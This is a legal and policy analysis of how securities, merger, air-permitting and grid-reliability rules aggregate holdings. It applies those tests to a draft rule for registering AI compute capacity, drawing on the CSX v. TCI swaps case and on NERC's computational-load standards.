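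Suppose three funds with different managers each own 2 percent of a company. They bought for their own reasons and have never spoken. Together they own 6 percent, but none of them has to report its stake.

The funds then agree to vote for a rival slate of directors. They become a group with 6 percent and must file within five business days, even though none of them has bought more shares. SEC staff treat the group as a new person that acquired its members' shares when they made the agreement. Each fund still beneficially owns only its 2 percent, unless the agreement gives it power over the others' votes. If the second and third funds promise to vote as the first directs, the first beneficially owns all 6 percent.

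Suppose the funds never made that agreement. Their managers meet, complain about the company's results and say how they are inclined to vote, but each remains free to decide. The funds are not a group, even if all three later vote the same way.

A group can also form below the threshold and cross it later. Two of the funds could agree to act together while holding a combined 4 percent, and they would not have to file a report. If one then bought another 1.5 percent, the group would hold 5.5 percent and would have to file. The SEC's 2023 rules count a member's later purchases as the group's, except for transfers between members, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules* explains.

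### The swaps in CSX

In 2006, the hedge fund TCI (The Children's Investment Fund) decided that the railroad company CSX would be worth more under different policies and perhaps different managers. Christopher Hohn ran TCI with a partner, Snehal Amin. A second hedge fund, 3G, run by Alexandre Behring, began buying CSX shares in February 2007. The two funds did not report that they were a group until December 19, 2007, when they were preparing to nominate directors. CSX sued them in March 2008.

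TCI at first bought no shares. It used cash-settled total return swaps, contracts with banks that gave it the gains and losses of owning shares without owning them. Suppose a swap covers 1 million shares priced at $40. If the price rises to $45, the bank owes the fund $5 million, and if it falls to $35, the fund owes the bank the same amount. The bank also pays the fund the equivalent of any dividends, and the fund pays the bank interest, as if it had borrowed the money to buy the shares.

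The bank usually buys 1 million real shares to protect itself against a rise in the share price. It can vote those shares, although it gains or loses almost nothing overall when their price changes. The fund bears the gains and losses but has no right to vote the shares or to receive them when the swap ends.

By the end of March 2007, TCI's swaps covered about 14 percent of CSX's shares. TCI had spread the swaps among eight banks so that none would hold more than 5 percent of the shares as a hedge and have to disclose its swaps with TCI. The split involved no subsidiaries or changes of ownership, since the banks were independent of TCI and of each other.

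In June 2008, Judge Kaplan ruled against both funds in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*. He thought there were persuasive arguments that TCI had beneficially owned the banks' shares, but he did not decide the question. He relied instead on the evasion clause and found that TCI had used the swaps to avoid reporting. On that reading, TCI should have reported once its swaps and shares together passed 5 percent, which they did before the end of 2006.

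SEC staff had advised Kaplan otherwise a week earlier. Willkie's *Federal District Court Rejects SEC Staff Position* (2008) reports the staff's view that a fund that wanted to avoid disclosure did not generally violate section 13(d) unless the transaction was a sham or created a false appearance. Under Kaplan's approach, a fund that chose swaps to stay hidden would have to report, while a fund that chose identical swaps because they were cheaper than borrowing would not. The staff's approach would usually treat the two funds alike, but it would leave a large economic position undisclosed.

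Kaplan worried that swaps let an investor take a company by surprise. CSX, however, knew about TCI's interest almost from the start, because TCI told it about a $100 million position within weeks and later claimed to own 14 percent. Other shareholders lacked this information, and the Williams Act, which created the reporting duty, was mainly for their benefit.

The case is harder because the banks' shares carried votes. From October 30, 2007, TCI moved swaps covering about 9 percent of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. Hohn admitted that he and Amin had discussed whether those banks might be helpful in a shareholder vote. A hedge fund inside Deutsche Bank also had its own position in CSX. These facts are evidence that TCI hoped to influence the banks' votes, but they are weaker than evidence that a bank had promised its vote.

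### Proving a group from conduct

TCI and 3G said they had reached no agreement before December 2007. They had no written agreement before then, and they argued that they had begun conversations by saying they were not forming a group. Kaplan replied that the law is concerned with "substance, not incantations and formalities", and inferred a group from what the funds did.

| Date in 2007 | What happened |
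|---|---|
| February 9–16 | 3G buys its first 8.3 million CSX shares |
| February 13 | Hohn emails Amin about "excitement" in CSX stock and asks to discuss "our friend alex" |
| February 22 to March 28 | 3G makes no CSX investments |
| March 29 | Amin and Behring meet, and 3G starts buying again that day |
| By April 18 | 3G has bought 11.1 million more shares, and TCI has bought 17.6 million, its first |
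| Late August to mid-September | Both funds reduce their positions |
| September 26 | Amin and Behring meet, and 3G starts buying again that day |
| October 8 | Each fund meets a possible candidate for the CSX board |

The funds had other ties. A fund affiliated with 3G had invested in TCI from the beginning, and Behring had sought out Hohn to learn about shareholder activism. Kaplan found that Hohn had told Behring the approximate size of TCI's stake in CSX.

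Some of the parallel conduct has an innocent explanation. Both funds reduced their positions after TCI began expressing worry about new railroad regulation in August, but any railroad investor might have sold for that reason. Both contacted CSX on May 9 to ask about a shareholder vote, but so did several others. 3G could also have copied a more experienced investor without any understanding between them.

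The two meetings are stronger evidence because 3G resumed buying on the day of each one. The witnesses also weakened their case with inconsistent testimony. Amin and Behring both claimed not to remember the March meeting, yet testified that they had not discussed their CSX holdings there. Hohn said at trial that he had wanted Behring's views on a Brazilian company mentioned in the February email, but in an earlier deposition he had claimed not to know that "alex" was Behring.

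Kaplan concluded that the funds had formed a group by February 13, 2007. The evidence for that date is weaker than for late March. The email shows that Hohn wanted to talk about Behring, and Kaplan inferred that Hohn feared 3G's heavy buying would attract attention. 3G then paused for five weeks, but the pause alone could have many explanations.

### What the appeals court decided

In July 2011 the Second Circuit agreed that a group can exist without a written agreement. Direct or circumstantial evidence can show a formal or informal understanding, and the central question is whether the members combined to pursue a common objective. But the understanding must concern acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of shares. Kaplan had found a group "with respect to CSX securities". The judges thought this too vague and sent the case back for more exact findings.

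They told him to consider only the shares that the funds owned outright. Those holdings passed 5 percent by April 10, 2007, so a group formed by then, whether in February or on March 29, should have reported by April 20 under the ten-day deadline of the time. If the funds had formed a group only on December 10, when they signed agreements with their first director candidates, their report nine days later would have been on time.

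The judges disagreed about whether the swaps made the fund the beneficial owner of the bank's shares, and they left the question open. Judge Winter wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not by itself make a fund the beneficial owner. He would have found ownership if the fund and the bank had an understanding about buying the shares, voting them or selling them to the fund when the swap ended.

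CSX also wanted to stop the funds from voting the 6.4 percent of its shares that they had bought after forming a group. Kaplan thought precedent prevented this, and the appeals court agreed because the funds had disclosed their plans about six months before the shareholder meeting. The court also canceled Kaplan's order against future violations and told him to reconsider it if he found a violation on the narrower ground. A late filer that discloses well before a vote can therefore keep its votes, although the SEC and the Department of Justice can seek penalties.

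### Swaps after CSX

In 2010, Congress amended the law so that a swap can make someone a beneficial owner only to the extent that the SEC provides by rule. The SEC readopted its definition unchanged in 2011, which kept the evasion clause but did not settle the dispute in CSX.

The SEC's proposed rule, *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2022), would have treated holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners. The final version, adopted in October 2023, contained guidance instead (SEC 2023). Schulte Roth & Zabel, the law firm that represented TCI in CSX, lists three situations in *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D* in which a holder counts as a beneficial owner: the derivative gives the holder power to vote or sell the shares, the holder uses the derivative as part of a plan to evade reporting, or the holder has a right to acquire the shares within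 60 days.

In July 2026 SEC staff narrowed the second situation. A standard cash-settled swap is not by itself evidence of a scheme to evade. The holder must also know, or recklessly ignore, that the swap creates a false appearance that its interest is only economic. Staff gave the examples of using a swap to direct how the bank votes its shares or to arrange a later purchase of them. They cited the 2008 letter that Kaplan had declined to follow.

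Under this interpretation, TCI would probably not have had to report merely because it spread its swaps among eight banks. A secret promise by Deutsche Bank to vote with TCI would change that, and a promise to deliver shares might too. Amin had told CSX that TCI could convert its swaps into shares at any time, and Kaplan believed the CSX official who reported this. But a cash-settled swap can be converted into shares only if the bank consents.

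Staff also told Bank of America in January 2026 that an ordinary derivative contract does not make a bank and its swap customer a group, according to *SEC Staff Issues Interpretive Letter on "Group" Status in Derivatives Transactions* (2026). The letter relied on the bank's assurances that it keeps sole discretion over its hedging and that the customer has no right to influence how the bank votes or sells the shares, according to Free Writings' *No Action Letter on Group Reporting Under Section 13(d) and 13(g)* (2026). A court can disagree with these staff positions, as Kaplan did.

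### Whether the group test deters discussion

Because a judge can infer a group from meetings and trades, investors may avoid lawful conversations. A pension fund with 2 percent of a company might want to discuss the company's poor results with other shareholders but worry that someone will later call them a group. If a group has more than 10 percent, its members may have to do more than file a form, because a separate rule can require each of them to give the company any profit from buying and selling the shares within six months.

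Winter argued in CSX that investors gain little from long, expensive lawsuits over circumstantial evidence and states of mind. He thought a narrower disclosure duty would at least let investors know what did not have to be disclosed.

The SEC responded in 2023 with guidance on common kinds of shareholder discussion. It had proposed rewriting its group rule to follow the statute's words about people who "act as" a group, but it dropped the change, according to Thompson Coburn's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Under the guidance, shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views on a company, meeting its managers together or telling each other how they intend to vote. They may form one if an investor who is about to file Schedule 13D tells others about the filing so that they will buy shares first, and they do.

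Later staff interpretations help to show when discussion among investors makes them a group. Several large shareholders are a group if they jointly hire an adviser to persuade a company to drop a planned share offering. Under an interpretation from November 2026, investors who negotiate together to buy new shares from a company are not a group for that reason alone, even if they share a lawyer. This applies only if each investor decides independently whether to invest and signs for itself, and the contract does not oblige them to act together afterward. Both sets of investors have a common representative, but only the first uses its combined holdings to pressure management.

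An investor that pressures a company may lose the right to use the shorter Schedule 13G, even if it acts alone. SEC staff said in February 2025 that this could happen if an investor threatened to vote against directors unless the company changed a policy. In September 2026 they added that an investor would not lose the right merely by answering a company's questions or asking it to clarify a filing. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026) warns that coordination with other shareholders still raises separate legal issues.

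The guidance gives good protection to investors who only talk. It is less useful to those who talk and then trade, because a court may still ask whether the conversation led to the purchase. Amin and Behring could lawfully meet to discuss railroads, and each could lawfully buy CSX shares, but doing both raised that question. A fund that wants to avoid the same difficulty can keep a record of why it bought, but a judge may not believe the record.

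## Which tests fit data centers

A rule for compute facilities must specify whose machines to add together, how close together they must be, whether they must do the same work, what period to consider, and whether the owner's intent matters. American regulators in other fields have answered these questions very differently.

| Rule | Whose holdings | How near | Same work? | What period | Does intent matter? |
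|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permitting, most industries | Activities under common control | Contiguous or adjacent, no set distance | Same two-digit industry code | None in the definition, but a separate doctrine joins related projects | Not in the definition |
| Air permitting, oil and gas | Activities under common control | Within a quarter mile | Same code and shared equipment | As above | Not in the definition |
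| Air permitting, Virginia data centers | Activities under common control | Under 0.125 miles yes, 0.25 or more generally no | Same code | Phases within five years, for minor sources | Not in the bands |
| Small power producers | Affiliated plants | Up to 1 mile yes, 10 or more no | Same energy resource | None set | Not in the bands |
| Merger notification | Everything under one ultimate parent | Any distance | No, but one seller or one company's shares | 180 days for assets, no limit for shares | Yes |
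| Securities reporting | Whoever can vote or sell the shares, and groups | Any distance | No, but one class of shares | Current holdings and rights usable within 60 days | Yes |

### Why distance matters in some fields

Most of these differences follow from what each rule is for. Air pollution does much of its harm near the plant that emits it. Two plants across a road from each other pollute the same neighborhood, so it makes sense to review them together. The case for doing so is much weaker when the plants are at opposite ends of a state.

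Merger law has no such reason to consider distance, because a company that buys two rivals in different states may still gain too much of a national market. Securities reporting has no such reason either, because shares have no location and an investor with 6 percent of the votes has the same influence from anywhere.

FERC's rule for small power producers uses distance for another reason. Congress wanted to help small producers, and several solar farms that are close together and have the same owner are probably one large project. Because distance is only evidence of this, FERC lets other evidence outweigh it when the farms are between one and ten miles apart.

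A compute facility rule could need either approach. If its purpose is to protect the electricity grid, location matters a lot. FERC's July 2026 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, cites several grid disturbances that data centers and similar loads caused or made worse. A 500-megawatt site that suddenly disconnects disrupts the local grid more than any one of five scattered 100-megawatt sites would, even if all five have the same owner.

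Location matters much less if the purpose is to find out who could train a powerful AI model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the computing used in training as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold as a way to pick out the models that deserve more scrutiny. On that reasoning, officials need to know how much computing one developer can apply to one model, wherever the machines are, because dividing them between two counties does not make the model less capable.

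A government that plans to inspect data centers also needs their addresses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty under which inspectors would monitor AI chips, argues that nobody can verify how chips are used without first knowing where they are. This is a reason to list every site, but officials can still count an owner's sites together when they compare the total with a threshold.

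### What lawmakers and regulators have proposed

Most of the recent American proposals concern electricity and set their thresholds in megawatts. The most advanced comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the power grid, subject to FERC's approval. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by the end of 2026 and said it expected criteria for registering the owners of those loads by the same date.

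NERC had already published draft criteria in April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), the criteria covered anyone who used or hosted at least 1 megawatt of computing load, if a single grid connection at 60 kilovolts or more served a total load of at least 20 megawatts. An owner could have avoided them by splitting a campus between two connections, each serving less than 20 megawatts.

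The August version is harder to avoid in this way. It applies to a site with a total connected load of at least 50 megawatts, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more "from one or more points of connection", according to Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*. A site is "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location" that mainly houses computing equipment. NERC did not set a distance for a single location, so an owner with two buildings half a mile apart would face the same uncertainty as an air permit applicant.

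Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposal had passed its final industry ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November.

The words "buildings, structures, or installations" resemble the Clean Air Act's definition of a stationary source. They are also common words for a physical site, so the resemblance does not show that NERC borrowed them.

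A bill in the U.S. Congress would instead combine facilities behind a single point of interconnection if most of them mainly hold computing equipment and their combined peak demand exceeds 50 megawatts. The bill has the same gap as NERC's April draft.

Florida's SB 484 also uses 50 megawatts but measures demand at a single location. Florida State University College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* notes that the law excludes a customer's loads at other locations but includes customers that run their equipment in a shared data center at that location.

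A Kentucky bill takes nearly the opposite approach. As introduced, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026) would add "all loads of affiliated companies and companies with common ownership" to a data center's own load, no matter how far apart the sites are. Owners whose combined load exceeds 50 megawatts would have to file a plan, backed by a bond, for removing the data center and returning the land to farming. The bill covers only data centers on land that was taxed as agricultural in the ten years before construction.

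This wording would stop a developer from dividing one campus among several companies, but it suits the bill's purpose poorly. A 5-megawatt data center on former farmland would need a plan if its owner's affiliates used 46 megawatts elsewhere, even in factories. An independent 40-megawatt data center next door would not need one, although it would probably cost more to remove.

The closest parallel to the air-permitting test is a definition that a Utah legislative committee heard in August 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026) treats two or more buildings as one facility if their owners or operators are the same or under common control, and if the buildings operate as an integrated system through shared electrical service, shared cooling or water infrastructure, or a shared private network.

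Utah's proposal therefore keeps the common-control test, replaces the industry-code test with a functional condition, and has no distance limit. Its text does not mention air permitting, so this comparison is an inference from the wording.

Writers on AI policy have drawn a more explicit comparison with banking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The name comes from the practice of breaking up financial transactions to evade money-laundering rules.

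### Distance

Distance is a good test for a rule about power supply, land use or the physical security of a site, because the thing being regulated is in one place and officials can check a map. A fixed distance with a stated presumption, like FERC's, would give developers more certainty than NERC's undefined "single location". Measuring between buildings or equipment would also prevent an owner from separating two sites by selling a strip of land, which Virginia's method may allow.

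Physical proximity is a poor test of whether machines can work together. Machines a few feet apart in a shared data center may serve different customers and never exchange data, while one developer may train a single model on machines in several countries. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and calls the assumption that the most advanced training happens in identifiable, centralized data centers "increasingly fragile".

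These examples show that a property line or distance limit would be an unreliable way to tell which machines belong to one training run. Ten billion parameters is small for a modern AI model, though, so a developer might lose speed or quality by training a leading model across separate sites.

A test based on network speed, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, has a related weakness, because some training methods need very little communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. These machines could work together over links far slower than the 2024 limit.

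The proposed treaty deals with this by counting chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform work together. This is the better use of distance in a rule about AI training. It avoids arguments about whether neighboring machines are really connected, and it gives an owner no reason to build farther away, because distance alone does not keep machines from being counted together.

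### Control by a parent company

Counting everything under one ultimate parent is the easiest of these tests to check, because companies already work out which subsidiaries they control when they file merger notifications. This test also stops a company from avoiding the rules by splitting its machines among subsidiaries.

The 2024 proposal did not clearly do this. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) notes that the proposal applied to American companies and their foreign branches but did not mention subsidiaries. Commerce could have resolved this with a sentence attributing each subsidiary's machines to its ultimate parent, but it would also have had to count an owner's separate clusters together.

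A register based on the merger rules would have to drop the 180-day period, the focus on a single seller, and the exception for corporations that the same foreign government controls directly.

Even with these changes, an ownership test would miss much of the computing that AI developers use, because a developer may rent all its machines from cloud companies. In a shared data center, the landlord may own the building while its customers own the machines. Adding up the landlord's property would then measure the size of the building accurately but mislead regulators about who could train a model.

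The electricity proposals show why rules with different purposes should treat these customers differently. Florida's law includes them in a site's total, which is reasonable because their machines all draw power at the same location. NERC's August draft assigns duties to the company that owns and maintains the site and the company that operates it. A customer with a few racks would probably be neither. Covering only those companies may be enough for a grid regulator, but someone trying to find large AI developers would need to know which customers had the machines.

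Securities law is a better model for this purpose because it attributes a share to whoever has power over it, even if someone else is the registered owner. A compute facility rule could similarly attribute a machine to anyone who has or shares the power to decide what it computes. A developer that rented machines from four cloud companies would then have to count them all together.

The 60-day rule could also be adapted to count capacity that a developer has the right to acquire soon. If a developer has a contract that lets it take over another data hall next month, that capacity is nearly as useful as machines it already has. Counting such rights would stop a developer from staying below the threshold by taking delivery only when a training run begins.

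Both the cloud company and the developer might then have to report the same machines. This is acceptable when each compares its own total with the threshold, but national totals would need an identifier for each site or cluster to avoid counting machines twice.

### The power to dictate

EPA's Meadowbrook test could reach arrangements that ownership percentages miss, because one company can dictate to another through a contract. But the test works only if the rule states which decisions matter. EPA limited it to decisions that affect air pollution requirements, on the reasoning that control should relate to what the permit regulates. At a data center, different companies often control different things:

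| Power over | Who usually has it | What a rule might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The building and its electricity | The landlord or site operator | Grid reliability, land use, physical security |
| The machines and their network | The cloud company or whoever owns the equipment | Locating chips and recording who has them |
| The workload | The developer or other customer | Oversight of AI training |

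A rule that referred only to "control of a data center" could apply to any of these companies, and each could argue that the rule applied to another. Specifying which decision counts as control would remove most of the room for that argument. For example, a rule about training could cover anyone who can decide which training jobs run on the machines.

The relevant facts also depend on the decision being made. Who controls the security guards does not matter for an air permit, but it might be one of the most important facts for a rule meant to protect AI models from theft.

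EPA's distinction between dictating and influencing still seems useful for data centers. A cloud company influences its customers through its prices and can end their contracts, but it does not usually choose which models they train. But a customer with exclusive use of a building for several years may decide everything that runs there. It would be fair to attribute the workload to that customer, even though it owns neither the building nor the machines.

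The test would be harder to apply than a 50 percent rule because officials would have to read contracts, so it works best as a supplement to a test of parent-company control. Ownership can settle most cases, and officials can turn to contracts when one party owns the machines and another chooses the work.

### A functional condition in place of industry codes

Industry codes would add little to a compute facility rule. They would rarely distinguish one data center from another, and a rule that counts only computing capacity would already exclude a neighboring power plant.

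A test of business type can create a gap in coverage. Utah's proposal excludes a facility whose computing equipment supports a main business other than processing, storing or transmitting data. A carmaker that trained AI models for its own vehicles might argue that its data center is excluded because it supports a car business. NERC's August definition avoids this problem by describing what the equipment does, and it lists AI training as one of the uses.

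The case for replacing the code with a functional condition is strongest for rules about sites. Two nearby data centers with the same owner may have separate power supplies, and a grid regulator might have good reason to treat them separately. A condition like Utah's would allow this if they also had separate cooling and networks.

Idsal concluded in 2019 that considering function had created the burden EPA feared when it rejected a functional test in 1980. But her criticism applies mainly to open-ended questions about how two operations are related. The 2016 oil and gas rule made a narrower condition workable by specifying shared equipment. Utah's list of electrical, cooling and network connections is similar, and officials can check most of them on engineering drawings.

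The 1980 objection still applies to a test of whether machines work on the same task. Developers can change the workload every day, so the answer would depend on logs that officials may find hard to obtain or interpret. A cable between two buildings shows that they can exchange data, but not whether they are training one model.

The items on Utah's list also differ as evidence that sites are training AI together. A shared substation matters to the grid but is weak evidence of joint training, and a shared cooling system is even weaker. A private network is better evidence, but a developer could avoid Utah's network condition by sending training data over the public internet, as INTELLECT-1's developers did.

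A rule about AI training would therefore be simpler if it dropped the functional condition and added up all the suitable machines that one person controls. This would sometimes combine machines that never work together, but they could often be used together later, and the owner is best placed to do that. The rule should count only chips suited to AI work, so that it doesn't cover companies that just have many ordinary servers.

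Dropping the condition would probably increase the number of companies covered. The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its 2024 proposal, according to Mayer Brown (2024). That estimate is a poor guide to today's number because it used a definition that did not add separate clusters together, and developers have built a lot since.

### Rated capacity and actual use

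Air permitting measures what a source could emit, and the nearest equivalent for a data center is how much its equipment could compute at full capacity. The 2024 proposal used the theoretical maximum speed of a cluster. It excluded the higher speeds chips can reach by skipping some zeros in a calculation, called sparsity, so that companies would calculate the figure the same way.

Officials can calculate rated capacity before a site opens, and an owner can't fall below the threshold by leaving machines idle for a month, as it could if the test measured actual use. Florida and Kentucky instead use actual or expected peak demand. That suits a law about electricity, but owners could more easily keep peak demand below a threshold, and forecasts of it can be wrong.

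The definition of capacity needs care. Utah would add the power a data center can draw under contract to the rated output of the generators on its site. The text does not exclude backup generators, so a data center with a 60-megawatt grid contract and 60 megawatts of backup generators would have a capacity of 120 megawatts, even if its computers never used more than 60. That would put it in Utah's higher category, which starts at 100 megawatts.

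An owner might also ask to stay below the threshold by promising to use only part of its capacity, as a synthetic minor source does in air permitting. This is less convincing for computing than for pollution. A generator does harm only while it runs, so limiting its hours reduces the harm, but a developer could keep its machines within a limit for most of the year and exceed it during an important training run. Officials might accept a physical limit, such as a grid connection too small to run all the machines at once, but a promise about use would require close monitoring.

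The threshold may also need to change. *An International Agreement* relies on an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cluster one-ninth the size could produce the same result two years later. The FTC adjusts its merger thresholds every year for economic growth, and a rule about AI training could have a similar annual review that usually lowered the threshold.

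Another way to set a threshold is by the share of load it would cover, as NERC's choice of 50 megawatts shows. By Brinckman's figures, sites above that size would account for about 86 percent of the 79,502 megawatts of data center load that NERC expected by the end of 2027. A 75-megawatt threshold would cover about 80 percent. These calculations describe sites that developers planned before the rule existed, so coverage could fall if developers responded by building more 49-megawatt sites.

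### Phases and evasion

A register of existing capacity does not need a look-back period. If a company has enough machines today to meet the threshold, it does not matter when it bought them. Securities law works this way, and so does merger law for shares that a buyer already holds.

If a duty applies before construction, the rule needs a period within which phases are counted together. Otherwise, a developer that needed a license for a large campus could apply for one small building at a time. Virginia's five-year period for minor sources is a reasonable starting point, since EPA's three-year presumption would be easier to wait out. The rule could also count any later phase that the developer had already announced, financed or promised to a tenant, even if it fell outside the period.

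Developers could still split projects in some ways, so the rule would need an avoidance clause. Section 801.90 of the merger rules is a better model than a general warning about artificial separation, because it requires officials to look at both the purpose and the substance of a transaction. Under such a clause, a developer could lawfully build one data center just below the threshold and stop. If the developer planned a larger project and divided the contracts only to avoid reporting, officials could add the parts together.

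The rule should also assign the burden of proof. Officials could presume that two sites are one undertaking if they have the same owner and main customer and were built within a year of each other. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence of an independent reason for separating the sites. The presumption is fair if its only consequence is that the developer must register. Before imposing a large fine, the government should have to prove that the developer meant to evade the rule or recklessly ignored the risk that it was doing so.

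Compute structuring is hard to detect because each cloud provider sees only its own part of a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that providers might notice it from how much data the machines exchange and which addresses they contact, but warns that this would be difficult unless providers shared information. Developers could also disguise the pattern by synchronizing the machines less often.

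Securities law avoids part of this problem by requiring the holder to add up its own shares. A compute facility rule could require the same of developers, since a developer knows where it has rented machines. Officials could then check the developer's total against cloud companies' reports about their largest customers.

Two independent developers might also pool their machines to train one model. The group test in securities law could cover them if the rule required an understanding to train together. Without that limit, companies might worry that ordinary activities, such as sharing research or exchanging internet traffic, would make them a group. A written agreement would be good evidence, but the dispute in *CSX* suggests that proving an informal one can be slow and uncertain.

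### How much the duty costs

How broad an aggregation rule should be depends partly on the burden of being counted. An owner wrongly treated as a major source of air pollution may face a long review, new controls and a delay in construction, while one wrongly added to a register may only have to complete a form. A government can therefore count more broadly for registration, where missing a large developer is probably the more serious mistake.

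The same breadth would be harder to defend if the rule could stop a company from building or using a data center. Officials could use a broad test to decide who registers and a narrower one to decide who needs a license. They could then use the register to see which sites actually work together before requiring a license.

Registration can also bring obligations beyond being listed. Under NERC's proposal, owners and operators would have to meet standards on grid studies, computer models of their equipment, communications and recording disturbances. In *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, Steptoe warned clients that the April draft carried potentially significant enforcement risk. A lawmaker who copied a broad aggregation rule from a simple register into a program like this would subject everyone the rule covered to technical standards and enforcement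 risk as well as paperwork.

Even a simple register needs someone who can certify its accuracy. A landlord may know how much power each customer uses but not which chips it has installed, while the customer knows its chips but may not know the total for the building. Requiring either one to certify everything would recreate the problem that worried EPA at Meadowbrook.

Each company could instead certify only what it controls, and the government could add up the figures. But a small customer would still need to know when it has to report. Under NERC's April draft, a customer with 1 megawatt could have had to register because of the total load at a connection it shared with others. A compute facility rule that worked this way should require the landlord to tell its customers when the building passes the threshold, or set a reporting threshold that each customer can check from its own records.

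## A draft rule applied to six ownership patterns

Suppose a government wants to know who could train a large AI model, and requires anyone with at least 100 megawatts of computing capacity to register. Capacity means the maximum power that a person's AI chips and their servers can draw. The 100-megawatt threshold is only illustrative, and a real rule would need evidence for its number. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, describes plans for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips, or about 43,000 chips per 100 megawatts.

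A first draft of the aggregation clause might read:

1. Control: A person means an ultimate parent and every company it controls. Control means a right to at least half of a company's votes, profits or assets on dissolution, or a right to name at least half of its directors.
2. Distance: A person must add together its machines at all sites, however far apart they are.
3. Use: A person has the capacity of the machines it owns, and of any machines whose work it has or shares the power to direct.
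4. Time: The total includes machines that the person has a right to own or use within 60 days.
5. Avoidance: Officials may ignore any arrangement that a person makes to avoid registering.

Items 1 and 5 adapt the merger rules. Items 3 and 4 adapt the SEC's rule on beneficial owners.

### Four tests and their results

Six ownership patterns show where the draft rule works and where other tests would produce a different result. Each pattern totals 120 megawatts, so the result depends on what officials add together and whose total they compare with the threshold.

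To apply the air-permitting test, officials would count megawatts instead of tons. They would use EPA's 2019 reading of "adjacent" and its 2018 reading of control, but control would mean the power to dictate which machines are installed and what they compute, rather than decisions about pollution. The industry condition is always met because all the machines process data. The second test, Virginia's, differs only in its distance bands. The third adds up everything under one ultimate parent, regardless of location. The fourth adds up all the machines whose work one person can direct, and combines the totals of people who act together.

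Applying the rule requires a few assumptions about who owns and controls the machines. In the first three patterns, the subsidiaries own the machines and use them for the parent's own work. The tenants in the shared data center own and run their machines separately. The AI company with three landlords rents both the space and the machines, in three different cities. In the last pattern, a joint company owns the machines, and its two owners must agree on what it runs.

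The table shows whether anyone reaches 100 megawatts.

| Pattern | Air test, 2018 control | Virginia's bands | Ultimate parent | Group or right of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two 60 MW sites 0.2 miles apart, owned by two subsidiaries of one parent | Probably yes | Case by case | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The same sites 3 miles apart | Probably no | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Six 20 MW sites in six states, one parent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
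| 4. A 120 MW shared data center with two unrelated 60 MW tenants | No | Probably no | No | No, unless the tenants act together |
| 5. One AI company renting 40 MW from each of three unrelated landlords | No | No | No | Yes |
| 6. A 120 MW site owned 50/50 by two companies | Yes, once | Yes, once | Yes, for each owner | Yes, for each owner |

### One parent with several sites

In pattern 1, the parent can dictate to both subsidiaries, so only adjacency is in doubt. An official would probably treat sites 1,056 feet apart as adjacent under EPA's reading, while Virginia would decide case by case. That uncertainty would complicate a register without improving it, because the parent has the same 120 megawatts whether or not the sites count as adjacent.

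Moving one site three miles away changes the result under both air tests but almost nothing else. Light crosses three miles of optical fiber in about 24 microseconds, so the distance does little to hinder using both sites for one training run. The register should still include both sites.

The mistake grows with the number of sites. A company could own fifty 99-megawatt data centers, each three miles from the next, and under either air test it would not have to register any of the 4,950 megawatts.

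Counting by parent or by use can instead overcount. Suppose each of the six sites in pattern 3 only answers chatbot queries from users in its own state. A total of 120 megawatts then overstates how much computing the parent devotes to any one job. That error is tolerable as long as the only duty is to register.

Item 2 could also cover trivial amounts of equipment. A bank with a few AI servers in each of two hundred offices would have to list every one of them. The rule could leave out sites below 1 megawatt without creating much of a loophole, because anyone trying to hide 100 megawatts that way would need more than a hundred sites.

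The parent should file in all three patterns, because the manager of one subsidiary may not know what the others own. The merger rules, as reproduced by the FTC, let the ultimate parent file or authorize a company in its group to file, and that option would work here too.

### One landlord with two tenants

Lake Mariner, a campus in western New York, is a larger version of pattern 4. TeraWulf, which also mines bitcoin there, has leased 60 megawatts to Core42 and 380 megawatts to Fluidstack, both cloud companies, according to its 2025 results. TeraWulf doesn't own all of the land. Its subsidiaries hold 162.7 acres under ground leases, which give access to power and infrastructure for up to 750 megawatts, according to a TeraWulf securities filing.

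Under the 2018 test, TeraWulf would not control its tenants' computing as their landlord unless it could dictate what they installed or ran. A tenant would not control TeraWulf just because TeraWulf needed the rent. In the Meadowbrook letter, EPA (2018) reasoned that a facility might be unable to operate profitably without another company yet still make its own decisions.

Virginia regulators might be more willing to combine the tenants. The state's distance bands don't settle the question when everyone is in one building, but the environmental consultants ALL4 (2026) told data center developers that a common operator could also matter in Virginia. If one company operated both tenants' halls, an official might count them together.

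That result would be wrong for this register. Core42 can't train a larger model with its 60 megawatts at Lake Mariner merely because Fluidstack has 380 megawatts on the same campus. Core42 should register only if it has another 40 megawatts elsewhere.

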